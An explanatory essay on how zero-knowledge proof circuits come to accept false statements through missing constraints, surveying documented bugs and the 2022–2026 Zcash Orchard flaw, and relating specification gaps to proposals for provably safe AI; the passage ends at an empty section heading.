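# What underconstrained circuit bugs in cryptographic proof systems reveal about AI safety specifications

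## What a zero-knowledge proof establishes and what it takes for granted

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else about it. Private cryptocurrencies use them to show that a payment is valid without showing who paid whom, and some blockchains use them so that the computers on the network don't all have to repeat the same calculation. Cryptographers have proved, for the schemes in wide use, that a cheater has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Yet deployed systems do accept false statements. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), collected 141 security flaws from 2018 to 2024, most of which let a false statement through. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), disclosed that part of the cryptocurrency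 Zcash had run from May 2022 to June 2026 with equations that false inputs could satisfy.

The question also matters to people who want provably safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, that would combine three components. A world model would describe mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification would describe mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would certify that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper lists the "gap between what was specified and what was intended" among the hard problems of AI safety. Engineers already use zero-knowledge proofs with large sums at stake, and they can look up what happened when a specification differed from what was intended.

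### What the prover proves

The prover makes the claim, and the proof verifier checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. The proof verifier is unrelated to the safety verifier in the AI proposals. Both the prover and the proof verifier see a public input, x. The prover also holds a witness, w, the often secret values that make the claim true. If the claim is "I know the password behind this stored fingerprint", the fingerprint is the public input and the password is the witness.

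Proof systems work on polynomial equations over a finite field, so someone must first translate every claim into that form. The simplest kind of finite field is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for some prime p, with results that wrap around when they reach p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, and −1 is 6. Every number except zero has an inverse, which is the number that multiplies with it to give 1. The inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which wraps around to 1. An equation that holds in one field may not hold in another. *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of 2 + 3, which is zero modulo 5 but not modulo 7. In practice the primes are much larger. The default prime in Circom, the most popular language for this kind of programming, has 77 digits (Circom, *Basic Operators*). Programmers sometimes forget that the numbers wrap around, which is easy to do with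 a prime that large.

Each equation is a constraint, and a set of constraints that together express a computation is a circuit. (The word comes from electronics; there is no hardware involved.) One common format allows a single multiplication per constraint: the product of two linear expressions must equal a third. Move every term to the left-hand side and the whole circuit becomes C(x, w) = 0, where C is a list of polynomials that must all vanish together. What the prover proves then always has the same shape:

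> For the public input x, there is a witness w such that C(x, w) = 0.

Most modern systems also prove that the prover knows such a w. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits consider this the most important property to establish for blockchains. The password example needs this property because some password that fits the fingerprint will usually exist whether or not the prover knows it.

A good proof system is sound and complete. Soundness means that the verifier does not accept a false statement, except with negligible probability. If it fails, people can forge proofs. The guarantee usually holds against provers with limited computing power, and a typical target is 128 bits, meaning a forgery should take on the order of 2^128 steps. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest proof of a true statement, so if it fails, honest provers can be rejected. A third property, secrecy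 of the witness, gave the field its name but matters little here. Some systems omit it because their designers only need proofs that are short and quick to check.

In both definitions, "the statement" is the statement about C. The verifier decides using only the public input x, the proof and a key that encodes C. So a proof system guarantees that the equations have a solution, but not that they express what the person who wrote them intended. Coglio, McCarthy and Smith (2023) point out in *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* that unless the low-level equations are equivalent to the high-level description, the proof "may not quite prove what is expected".

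### A zero test modulo 7

The textbook example is a circuit from Circom's standard library that tests whether a number is zero. The output `out` should be 1 if the input `in` is 0, and 0 for every other input. An ordinary program would use an if-statement, but a circuit has only addition and multiplication. Pure arithmetic can do the job, because every nonzero number raised to the power p − 1 gives 1, so that 1 − `in`^(p−1) is the right answer. With a 77-digit prime and one multiplication per constraint, though, this takes a few hundred constraints. Programmers prefer to ask the prover for a hint: a helper value `inv`, which is supposed to be the inverse of `in`. Two constraints are then enough:

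- `out` = 1 − `in` · `inv`
- `in` · `out` = 0

Here `in` and `out` form the public input and `inv` is the witness. In arithmetic modulo 7 with `in` = 3, an honest prover supplies `inv` = 5, so `in` · `inv` = 1 and `out` = 0. The second constraint also holds, since 3 · 0 = 0. The output is correct because 3 is not zero.

Without the second constraint, a prover who supplies `inv` = 0 gets `out` = 1 − 3 · 0 = 1, and the remaining equation holds, so the circuit accepts the false claim that 3 is zero. The table lists all seven values of `inv` that a prover could supply for `in` = 3.

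| `inv` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `out` = 1 − 3 · `inv` | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 · `out` (must be 0) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

With both constraints, only the column for `inv` = 5 passes. With only the first, all seven pass, so the prover can produce any output. *Non-Deterministic Witness*, a documentation page from Veridise, a firm that audits such code, uses the same broken circuit with 2 as its example output, which is neither a yes nor a no. Over all seven possible inputs, the full circuit allows seven pairs of input and output, all correct. The circuit with only the first constraint allows 43 pairs, 36 of them wrong.

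The honest software computes `inv` correctly, but that does not make up for a missing constraint. Circom has one symbol that assigns a value to a variable and another that also adds a constraint. The line that computes `inv` has to use the first, because "the inverse of `in`, or 0 if there is none" is not a polynomial of the kind a constraint can hold. That line runs on the prover's own machine, and a dishonest prover can replace it. Stephens, Pailoor and Dillig explain in *Automated Verification of Consistency in Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* that any values that satisfy the constraints yield a proof that verifies, whether or not the official program produced them. Ordinary testing is of little use here because every honest run satisfies both the complete circuit and the broken one.

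A circuit can leave part of the witness undetermined without being faulty. When `in` is 0, even the complete circuit allows any value of `inv`, because 0 times anything is 0 and `out` is 1 regardless. Takahashi and colleagues list every solution of this circuit modulo 3 and find three possible helper values for the input 0 but only one output. They therefore ignore the helper values and call a circuit underconstrained only if it accepts an input-output pair that the intended computation would never produce. Determinism is a narrower property, which requires the constraints to allow only one output for each input. The second constraint restores determinism in the zero test, but in other circuits the single permitted output can still be wrong.

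The proof system worked correctly when it accepted "3 is zero". Without the second constraint, the statement being proved is only that some value `inv` satisfies 1 = 1 − 3 · `inv`, which is true because `inv` can be 0. The remaining constraint is a correct circuit for a different claim, "if `in` is zero, then `out` is one", which leaves `out` open for all other inputs. The only error is the label "zero test", which is not part of the statement being proved.

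"Soundness" therefore has two senses, which the literature does not always distinguish. The soundness of a proof system is relative to C. The soundness of a circuit is relative to some description of what C is for. Coglio and colleagues define circuit soundness by comparing the set of input-output combinations that the circuit allows with the set that the description allows. The circuit is sound if the first set is contained in the second, complete if the second is contained in the first, and correct if the two are equal. They add that soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a circuit with no solutions is trivially sound. A system needs both a sound proof system and a sound circuit, and the famous theorems of cryptography establish only the soundness of the proof system.

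### From intention to deployment

A real application has more parts than this. Suppose that a lender wants applicants to prove that they owe nothing, without opening their accounts. Between that wish and a paid-out loan lie six links:

1. The intention: lend only to people who are free of debt.
2. The written protocol, a document which lays down what debts count, who signs the balances, and that their total must be zero.
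3. The circuit, in which a programmer turns the protocol into constraints, a zero test among them, and a compiler turns the programmer's text into the final equations.
4. The proof system, a published scheme with a security theorem.
5. The verifier software that implements the scheme's check.
6. The deployment: the website or blockchain program that hands the public input to the verifier and releases the money when the answer is yes.

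The security theorem applies only to the fourth link and assumes the others hold. If the website never checks that the balances belong to the applicant, a debt-free friend can supply the proof, and every equation in it will be correct. Chaliasos and colleagues divide the technical part of this chain into four layers (circuit, compiler, proof system and surrounding application). They found flaws in each, so they object to the common view that these systems are "just math".

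Programmers can avoid writing a circuit for every application by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a proof system whose circuit encodes a processor and can therefore prove the execution of ordinary programs. In the process that *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) describes, the developer writes a program in a conventional language such as Rust and compiles it to a fixed instruction set, usually the open standard RISC-V. The zkVM runs the program, logs every step, and checks the log against groups of constraints, such as one for addition and one for memory, with further arguments to tie the groups into a single consistent execution. Using one circuit for every program removes much error-prone work, but a missing constraint in the processor affects every application that runs on it. The program itself can still compute the wrong thing, in which case the zkVM proves that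 the program produced that result. The stakes are rising because the Ethereum Foundation wants zkVMs to prove ordinary Ethereum blocks, so that checking the chain no longer requires running every transaction again (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026, *Introducing zkvmBlast*).

A formal specification is the mathematical statement that a proof is about. Faults along the chain fall into three gaps. The first is between intention and specification, where the specification permits something its designers meant to forbid, or forbids something they meant to permit. For example, the lender's protocol might count bank loans but omit credit cards. The second is between specification and implementation, where the running system does not satisfy the written specification, as when the protocol requires a total of zero and the circuit accepts a total of 3. The third is between model and reality, where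 a proof holds in an idealised model that the deployed system or the world does not match. Many security theorems, for instance, treat a hash function as a source of perfect randomness, an idealisation behind the widely used Fiat–Shamir method. The lender's protocol also assumes that nobody has stolen the bank's signing key.

People who work on formal verification often distinguish only two gaps. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong essay by an advocate of such methods, calls them the "spec-implementation gap" and the "world-spec gap", and holds that a proof of correctness closes only the first. That seems right, but the second gap covers two different mistakes, specifying the wrong requirement and having a wrong picture of the world, which need different repairs. Rereading the lender's protocol might reveal the forgotten credit cards, but it would never reveal the stolen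 key. Verification can also add a model of its own, because engineers who want to prove something about a zkVM first build a mathematical copy of the code. If the copy is poor, they risk what Kolozyan and colleagues call "technically correct proofs that say nothing meaningful about the real system".

### Two readings of a missing constraint

One can reasonably place the broken zero test in either of two gaps, depending on what one counts as the specification.

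In a proof system, the circuit is the specification, because it alone defines which statements the verifier counts as true. Firsov and Livshits describe circuits as "a form of specification" and class errors in them as specification bugs rather than prover or verifier bugs. On this reading, the prover and verifier follow the specification correctly, but the specification is incomplete because it leaves out part of what the circuit's designer intended.

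Someone who has the written protocol will see an implementation error, because the protocol requires zero and the circuit accepts 3. Coglio and colleagues define correctness in this way, by comparing a circuit with a separate description. The Zcash flaw also fits this definition. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the written statement for a transaction included a condition that binds the transaction to the correct key, but the circuit failed to enforce that condition. For zkVMs, the separate description is the public RISC-V standard. If a zkVM executes an instruction wrongly and its constraints accept the result, the proof is valid for the circuit, but its claim about RISC-V is false.

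The choice between the readings matters in practice because the second requires a description separate from the circuit. Veridise concedes that its tool flags the sound zero test as well as the broken one, since telling them apart requires knowing what the circuit is for. No program could determine from the equation `out` = 1 − `in` · `inv` alone whether its author forgot a constraint or wanted the weaker claim. If the program also has the description "`out` is 1 if `in` is 0, and 0 otherwise" in a form it can process, comparing the two becomes a mathematical problem, and in this case an easy one.

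The same choice affects how much we can learn about AI from the record of circuit bugs. If a missing constraint is an implementation error, more and better verification would have caught it, and the record supports using formal methods. If it is a gap in the specification, verification against that specification would not have caught it. Which description fits a given bug depends on what its developers had written down beforehand, and how precisely.

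## How circuits come to accept false statements

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 flaws in the first systematic record of how proof systems fail in practice. They read 107 audit reports, 75 of which described flaws specific to zero-knowledge proofs, and took 101 flaws from them. Another 16 came from public disclosures and 24 from the bug trackers of popular projects. Ninety-nine of the flaws were in circuits, 23 in the software that creates and checks proofs, 13 in the surrounding applications and 6 in compilers.

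Almost all the circuit flaws (95) broke soundness, while 4 broke completeness, though a table in the same paper has 94 and 5. Sampling probably explains part of the imbalance. The team took mainly critical and high-impact findings from the audits, and a flaw that lets people forge proofs will be rated that way more often than one that turns honest users away. Flaws that turn honest users away also tend to surface early, because those users complain. Many of the cases lack a demonstrated exploit, and when the survey came out nobody had publicly reported a malicious attack through a flaw of this kind. By 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues could cite an attack on the privacy service Aztec Connect that took about $2.1 million.

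Later collections extend this record. The auditing firm zkSecurity, which took part in the survey, used the survey's data to start a public repository of reproduced bugs, which it describes in *Reproducing and Exploiting ZK Circuit Vulnerabilities*. Kolozyan and colleagues enlarged the set of Circom bugs from 29 to 70 by adding high-severity findings from audits and disclosures. Three of the 70 stem from a misimplemented specification, a root cause the survey did not list separately. For zkVMs, which the survey barely covered, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) collects 37 known bugs and reports 14 new ones, all of which the maintainers confirmed and patched.

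Chaliasos and colleagues sorted the 99 circuit flaws by root cause:

| Root cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 34 |
| Missing constraints on inputs | 25 |
| Value assigned but not constrained | 14 |
| Unsafe reuse of a component | 9 |
| Errors in field arithmetic | 8 |
| Faulty circuit or protocol design | 4 |
| Other | 5 |

The table's rows overlap, so it is best read as a rough ranking. For example, 0xPARC's *ZK Bug Tracker*, a community list of 27 bugs, puts a single flaw in the online game Dark Forest under four headings. The game's developers had used a standard component for comparing numbers, which works only if the numbers stay below a certain size, but had not enforced that limit. One could call that unsafe reuse, a missing input check or an arithmetic error.

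### Values that no constraint ties down

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that hides the link between a deposit and a later withdrawal. It hashes all deposits into a tree whose top value, the root, depends on all of them. To withdraw, a user proves that the tree contains one of their deposits, without revealing which. The circuit for the hash function came from Circom's standard library, and in 2019 Kobi Gurkan found that one line of it used `=` where it needed `<==`. According to Trail of Bits' *It pays to be Circomspect* (2022), the compiler at the time treated `=` as an assignment without a constraint. The official software still computed the hash correctly, but the circuit's equations did not constrain the result. A dishonest prover could therefore replace it with any number, and so fake a root and withdraw other people's money.

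The fix changed one symbol, and the current compiler rejects the old line. zkSecurity cites the case as evidence against the idea that attackers avoid this kind of code because it is too hard for them.

A second example comes from a circuit that two development teams, PSE and Scroll, built to prove Ethereum computations. One of Ethereum's instructions shifts a binary number to the left, so that a shift by 1 doubles it and a shift by 2 quadruples it. The circuit kept the shift distance in one variable and a copy of its lowest byte in another, and used the copy to work out which power of two to multiply by. The official code filled in both correctly, but no constraint required the copy to match the original byte, so a prover could prove that shifting 2 left by 1 gives 8 instead of 4.

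In Penumbra, a network for private payments, a circuit computed a key in one finite field. The program then converted the key to a different field outside the circuit, where conversion takes little computation, and fed the result back in as a new witness value. Chaliasos and colleagues explain that no constraint connected the new value to the old one, so a prover who changed it might have been able to spend the same money twice.

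RISC Zero's zkVM had the same kind of omission. Under the RISC-V standard, an instruction such as "remainder" reads its two inputs from registers, the processor's small storage slots, and writes the result to a third. According to OSV's *zkVM Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a missing constraint in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 let a malicious prover pass off the value of one input register as the value of the other. The remainder of 7 divided by 5 is 2, but if the machine reads the same number twice, the remainder is 0, and the verifier would have accepted 0 as the answer. Tkachov makes a stronger claim in *Circuit Breaker*, that a prover could obtain any remainder, even 50,000, but the official advisory does not include this claim.

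Christoph Hochrainer found the flaw in May 2025 and reported it for a bounty. RISC Zero corrected the circuit in version 2.1.0 and switched off the affected verifiers on blockchains. OSV lists the severity as 2.7, or "low", while RISC Zero rated the flaw critical, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025). The company's rating seems right for a bug that makes arithmetic forgeable. Before the release, Weightman had announced in *RISC Zero’s Path to The First Formally Verified RISC-V zkVM* that the company was using an automated tool to verify determinism across components of version 2.0, but such a check covers only the components that engineers put through it.

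### Missing range checks and borrowed components

Aztec, another system for private payments, stores money in notes. When somebody spends a note, the system publishes a serial number for it, called a nullifier, and rejects any later payment with the same nullifier. In Aztec 2.0, the nullifier depended on the note's position in a list. The programmers assumed this position was a 32-bit number but wrote no constraint to enforce it, so a larger number would also pass if it matched the true position in the 32 bits that counted. Each such number produced a different nullifier, which let the owner of a note spend it many times. Aztec's own team found the problem.

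Programmers sometimes leave out a range check on purpose, because every constraint adds to the prover's running time and they may expect the surrounding circuits to do the check. Scroll had a component that tested whether one number was less than another by using the bytes of their difference. Its developer left it to users of the component to check that these values were bytes, but developers elsewhere in Scroll assumed the component already did. Chaliasos and colleagues trace serious vulnerabilities in other parts of the code to this misunderstanding. Scroll resolved it by moving the check into the component.

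A component can also work correctly while the rest of the circuit fails to use its output. The circom-pairing library checks digital signatures for a bridge, a service that connects separate blockchains. Its inputs had to be smaller than a certain large prime, so the code ran ten comparisons to check them. Each comparison output 1 if the number was small enough and 0 if it was not. But no constraint required the outputs to be 1, so the circuit also accepted numbers that failed the comparison. A comment in the code described the check as if it were enforced. Auditors at Veridise found the error, and the fix requires the ten outputs to add up to 10. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest that a programming language that warned about unused outputs could have prevented the error.

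### Wrap-around and the trouble with division

A finite field has no natural order. Modulo 7, the number 6 is also −1, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is larger than 2. To compare numbers, a circuit therefore usually splits them into bits. For a three-bit number x, the constraints require each of the bits b₂, b₁ and b₀ to be 0 or 1, and also that

> 4 · b₂ + 2 · b₁ + b₀ = x.

This is complete over the ordinary whole numbers, but modulo 7 the value 0 has two binary representations. The bits 000 give 0, and the bits 111 give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which wraps around to 0. A prover who chooses 111 can make 0 look like 7, which is larger than any number in the field. The other six values have one representation each, because there are eight patterns of three bits and only seven values. Adding a constraint that excludes 111 solves the problem, as does restricting x to two bits if the application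 never needs a number above 3.

A larger prime does not remove the problem. Circom's default prime is 254 bits long, and there are about 1.32 times as many 254-bit patterns as field elements. Nearly a third of the field's elements therefore have two 254-bit representations unless the programmer excludes one.

Whole-number division combines this difficulty with several others. A field does have a division of its own, but it gives surprising results: 5 divided by 3 is 4 modulo 7, because 3 · 4 = 12, which wraps around to 5. A programmer who wants the schoolbook answer, 1 with remainder 2, asks the prover to supply the quotient and the remainder and then checks that

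> dividend = divisor · quotient + remainder.

Wrong answers can satisfy the equation alone. The remainder must also be smaller than the divisor, and the right-hand side must not wrap around. For example, in arithmetic modulo 7, a quotient of 4 and a remainder of 0 satisfy the equation for 5 divided by 3, because 3 × 4 + 0 = 12, which equals 5 modulo 7. The remainder is small enough, so only a limit on the size of the quotient rules this answer out.

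Several projects have omitted one of these side conditions. In the PSE and Scroll circuit, programmers forgot the condition against wrap-around, which in that circuit happens at 2^256. According to 0xPARC, a prover could use this to prove the false statement that 2^255 is divisible by 3, since 3 · 2^255 equals 2^256 + 2^255, which wraps around to 2^255. A Circom library for large integers limited the size of the quotient but not the remainder. Polygon's zkEVM, another circuit for Ethereum computations, was also missing a remainder constraint. zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block and Delta Layers* reports a subtler error in a system that publishes account changes on Ethereum. The code allowed the remainder to equal the divisor, so 6 divided by 3 could be 2 with remainder 0 or 1 with remainder 3.

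These errors still occur. In March 2026, Aztec contributor dbanks12 repaired a division circuit that compared the remainder with the divisor but never checked that the remainder fitted into the bit width of the numbers (*fix!: AVM was missing range check on remainder for div in ALU*, 2026).

The largest class of bugs in the survey is wrong translation of logic into constraints. These bugs arise when programmers have to rebuild an operation that every ordinary language provides, such as division, from additions and multiplications. They simplify the result to save constraints and lose some corner case.

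The case a circuit fails to handle need not involve arithmetic. In MACI, a voting system designed to resist collusion, a coordinator decrypts the votes and proves that the count follows the rules. A vote is invalid if it does not match the voter's public key. The circuit let the coordinator choose which key to check a vote against. It also checked that the key belonged to the right voter, but a failed check only marked the vote as invalid. A coordinator could therefore suppress a vote by pairing it with a wrong key, and the circuit would still accept the count.

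### Faulty designs and misread specifications

StealthDrop gave away tokens to people who could prove anonymously that they were entitled to them. To stop anyone from claiming twice, each claimant had to publish a nullifier, and the designers chose the claimant's digital signature on a fixed message. The circuit's constraints checked that the signature was valid, as the designers intended. But the signature scheme lets one person produce many valid signatures on the same message, and each new signature counted as a new nullifier, so people could claim repeatedly.

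To fix this, the circuit also had to control how the claimant produced the signature, which required the claimant's private key as an input. The team had wanted to keep private keys out of the circuit. The flaw followed from that decision, and anyone who took the design for granted would not have found it by reading the constraints more carefully.

Misread specifications are the opposite case, where a good description exists but the circuit departs from it. RISC-V has one register that always holds zero. A program may write to it, but the write has no effect. *Revealing Semantic Gaps* lists new flaws involving this rule in three zkVMs, Pico, OpenVM and RISC Zero. Another finding in Pico concerns a jump instruction. The standard requires the processor to clear the last bit of the jump address, which makes it even. Ordinary compiled programs hardly ever produce an odd address, so a developer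 could easily overlook the rule without any visible effect.

### Several outputs, or a single wrong one

Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a circuit can be underconstrained. The first is nondeterminism, where the constraints allow several outputs for the same input. GCVE's *RISC Zero Underconstrained Vulnerability* (2025) describes an example, another flaw in RISC Zero's zkVM. For some inputs to signed division, the circuit accepted more than one result, only one of which was correct. The second is a semantic mismatch, where the constraints accept something that no correct execution would produce. This can happen even when they allow only one output.

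The zero test can illustrate this kind of mismatch. Suppose a programmer replaces both of its constraints with `out` = 1 − `in`. The circuit gives the right answers for the inputs 0 and 1, which are 1 and 0. For the input 3, modulo 7, it forces `out` to be 5, although the right answer is 0. The circuit is deterministic because every input has exactly one output, but it is wrong for five of the seven inputs. A tool that looks for nondeterminism would not detect the error.

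The two kinds of fault differ in how easily testing reveals them. Honest runs never expose a missing constraint, as with the broken zero test. Tornado Cash's users could have made deposits and withdrawals indefinitely without discovering that the hash value was unconstrained, because their software always filled in the correct one.

A deterministic circuit with a wrong output is easier to catch. If the honest program computes `out` = 0 for the input 3 but the constraint requires 5, the proof fails, which alerts the developer to the bug. The mistake survives only if nobody tests that input or if the program and the constraints both contain it. Developers who have misread a standard may well make the same mistake in both, and their tests will then pass unless they compare the results with an independent implementation.

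To expose a missing constraint, a tester has to act as a dishonest prover and supply values that the official program would never compute. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses this method to test the compilers and libraries that turn source code into constraints. Most of the bugs this exposed came from missing constraints, and few came from wrong ones. One appears only when an elliptic curve calculation involves multiplication by zero, which has to be handled separately. Some were in standard libraries, where a single omission affects every application that uses the code, as with Tornado Cash's hash function.

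### Which gap each bug belongs to

To sort these bugs by gap, one has to ask whether a separate description existed that the circuit failed to meet.

Most of these bugs are gaps between specification and implementation. A hash function, a left shift, a remainder and the zero register of RISC-V all have exact public definitions, and the circuits for them broke those definitions. MACI's voting rules and the comment in circom-pairing were less formal, but each described a requirement that the constraints did not enforce. Aztec's 32-bit limit and Scroll's byte check are harder to classify, because each was an assumption that only some of the programmers held. If the specification of Scroll's component had required the caller to supply bytes, the component would have been correct and the error would have been in the circuits that used it.

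StealthDrop clearly shows a gap between intention and specification. A proof that the circuit met its description, "the nullifier is a valid signature", would have been correct but left the flaw in place. Finding the flaw required writing down the actual goal, one claim per person, and checking whether a valid signature guarantees it.

Wrap-around comes close to being a gap between model and reality, though none of the examples is squarely one. The programmers were thinking of ordinary whole numbers, but the circuit worked in a finite field or modulo 2^256. Someone could have proved one of the division circuits correct by treating it as equations over the whole numbers, but the proof would have established nothing about the deployed circuit.

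Only 4 of the 99 circuit flaws in the survey stem from faulty design, which suggests that a precise description and a proof that the circuit matches it would have prevented most of the rest. That proportion is probably too favourable to formal methods, though. Chaliasos and colleagues left out errors of logic that were not specific to writing circuits, and many wrong specifications would probably fall into that category. An auditor who checks code against the developers' own description is also more likely to notice that the code differs from it than that the description is wrong. And the definition of a remainder, which so many of these circuits implemented incorrectly, is about as short and uncontroversial as a specification can be.

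## The Zcash Orchard flaw, 2022 to 2026

Zcash keeps its private payments in separate pools, one for each generation of its privacy protocol. Orchard, the third, opened on 31 May 2022. At its peak it contained nearly 88% of all privately held coins, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). For four years Orchard's circuit lacked one equality constraint, and anyone who noticed could have spent the same money repeatedly.

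### One note, one nullifier

Like Aztec, Orchard stores money in notes and uses published serial numbers, called nullifiers, to stop people from spending a note twice. This works only if each note has exactly one nullifier. The network has no access to the note or the owner's keys, so it relies on a zero-knowledge proof that the nullifier is the right one.

Part of the input to a nullifier is a secret called the nullifier key. A different key would give a different nullifier, so the circuit must ensure that the spender uses the key that belongs to the note. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) describes how the protocol arranges this. A wallet combines its nullifier key with its authorising key, which approves payments, to compute a third key. This third key is the incoming viewing key, ivk, which the wallet uses to recognise money sent to it. Each address consists of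 two points on an elliptic curve, here called g and pk, that satisfy

> pk = [ivk] g,

where [ivk] g means g added to itself until there are ivk copies. The address is part of the note. A note therefore determines an address, the address determines the viewing key, and the viewing key determines the other two keys, because nobody can feasibly find a different pair that combines to the same result.

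The spender supplies all these keys as a witness, so the circuit has to check every step of this chain. It did not properly check the equation for pk.

### A base point tied only to itself

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Viewing keys are numbers too large for anyone to compute [ivk] g by adding g one copy at a time, so programs use a shortcut called double-and-add. To compute [13] g, for example, a program can double g to get [2] g, add g to get [3] g, double twice to get [12] g, and add g once more, which takes five operations instead of twelve.

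Each addition uses the base point g, so Orchard's circuit wrote g's coordinates into the witness at every step of the loop. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains that one constraint forced these coordinates to be the same at every step, but no constraint forced them to match the g in the address. A dishonest prover could therefore run the whole loop on a different point.

For example, suppose a circuit that multiplies modulo 7 should check that 3 times the base 2 gives 6. If the prover can replace the base with 4, the circuit will also accept 5 as the result, because 3 · 4 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Every possible result has some base that produces it, so the check no longer excludes any result. In Orchard, the equation for pk could likewise hold for keys unrelated to the note.

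Halo 2, the proof system that Orchard uses, has one function that writes a value into the witness and another that also constrains it to equal an existing value. The programmers had used the first where they needed the second. Tornado Cash's hash function had a similar error, using the wrong one of Circom's assignment symbols. The repair to Orchard uses the second function in the first step of the loop. The existing constraint already makes all the later values equal to the first, so this single copy constraint forces them all to match the correct point.

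The flaw let a spender give the same note several nullifiers and spend it once with each. It also let an attacker steal a note without its owner's spending key, but only after learning the note's contents, for instance by obtaining the owner's viewing key. In OSV's example, an attacker who had broken into the wallet software on someone's computer could have bypassed the separate hardware device that held their spending keys. OSV rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

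### Discovery and repair

The circuit had been audited several times while in use, and Wilcox and colleagues write that many of the world's best cryptographers had scrutinised it for years. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to search the protocol for vulnerabilities. Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it to examine the Orchard circuit, with his own prompts and auditing software, and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, he also confirmed on a private test network that the flaw could be used to create counterfeit coins.

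BlockSec argues that neither the expert nor the AI would have found the flaw alone, because years of human review and earlier runs with older models had both missed it. The older models' failure is weak evidence that the expert was needed, since the new model might have found the flaw with a less expert user.

The dates below follow OSV's timeline, in US Mountain time, with the release of the model and the public disclosure added.

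| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2022, 11:50 | Orchard opens with the flawed circuit |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 |
| 29 May, evening | Hornby finds the flaw |
| 29 May, 23:53 | Hornby reports it to engineers at Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) |
| 30 May, 06:30 | ZODL acknowledges the report |
| 1 June, about 21:30 | A soft fork disables Orchard |
| 2 June, 22:05 | A hard fork reopens Orchard with the corrected circuit |
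| 4 June | Shielded Labs discloses the flaw publicly |

Accounts that use later time zones, such as one by the news site The Defiant, date the two forks to 2 and 3 June.

Correcting the circuit also changed the key that encodes it, so every computer on the network had to switch to the new key at the same point. Developers call this a hard fork, because computers with the old software can no longer follow the network. ZODL began with a soft fork, which only makes existing rules stricter. The soft fork blocked every Orchard transaction but let other Zcash payments continue. In The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*, Josh Swihart explains that this first step reduced the risk of an attack without revealing the full problem. The coin's price fell by more than half after the disclosure.

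### How much an attacker could have forged

Wilcox and colleagues warn that an attacker could have created an "unlimited" amount of counterfeit money within Orchard. According to OSV, however, an attacker could not have inflated Zcash's overall supply without limit, because a public tally called the turnstile prevents more coins from leaving a pool than have entered it.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose honest users hold 100 coins in Orchard and an attacker forges another 1,000. Only 100 coins can leave, so the forgery causes no inflation in the rest of Zcash. But if the attacker withdraws 60 first, the honest users can get back only 40. The turnstile limits the total loss to what honest users had deposited, but they could lose all of it.

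OSV adds that the turnstile "confirmed the total supply remained intact". That is reassuring about the coins outside Orchard, but the tally does not count the notes inside the Orchard pool. BlockSec notes that an attacker could have withdrawn forged money in small amounts without triggering the safeguard. The shortfall would appear only when the remaining users together tried to withdraw more than the pool still held.

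### Why past exploitation is undetectable

An Orchard payment leaves a nullifier and a proof on the public record. The proof reveals nothing about the keys, and to anyone without the keys a nullifier looks like a random number. An observer therefore cannot tell from the nullifiers whether a note was spent twice, because Orchard is designed to hide which note each nullifier came from. Analysts can look for unusual patterns in how transactions split and merge notes, but OSV considers such evidence inconclusive because honest activity varies too much.

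Theft is easier to notice, because the rightful owner eventually finds that the note can no longer be spent. But the owner may not be able to tell whether the thief used this flaw or stole the spending key.

OSV reports no evidence of exploitation, but double spending would have left none. Wilcox and colleagues give better reasons for thinking that exploitation was unlikely: experts had overlooked the flaw for years, Hornby was using the newest tools to try to find flaws before attackers did, and engineers fixed this one within days of his report. This suggests that few people could have found the flaw in time to use it. It does not prove that nobody did, and a successful attacker would have had every reason to keep quiet. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, stresses that there is no way to know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and considers such fragility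 a fundamental problem with blockchains.

On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a successor pool called Ironwood and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. The turnstile now counts the coins as their owners move them out. When The Block reported the launch, about 40,000 coins had reached Ironwood and some 3.6 million were still in Orchard. Galaxy, a digital-asset company, estimates that roughly 11% had moved after two days. It argues that Orchard emptying without a shortfall would prove that nobody ever used the flaw.

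That conclusion is too strong. Theft would cause no shortfall because it creates no extra coins, and forged coins would cause none if they only took the place of coins whose owners had lost their keys. Wilcox claims less for the new pool. According to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, he sees its main purpose as letting users verify the current supply, not settling whether counterfeiting ever happened.

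### The follow-up audit and the search for a proof

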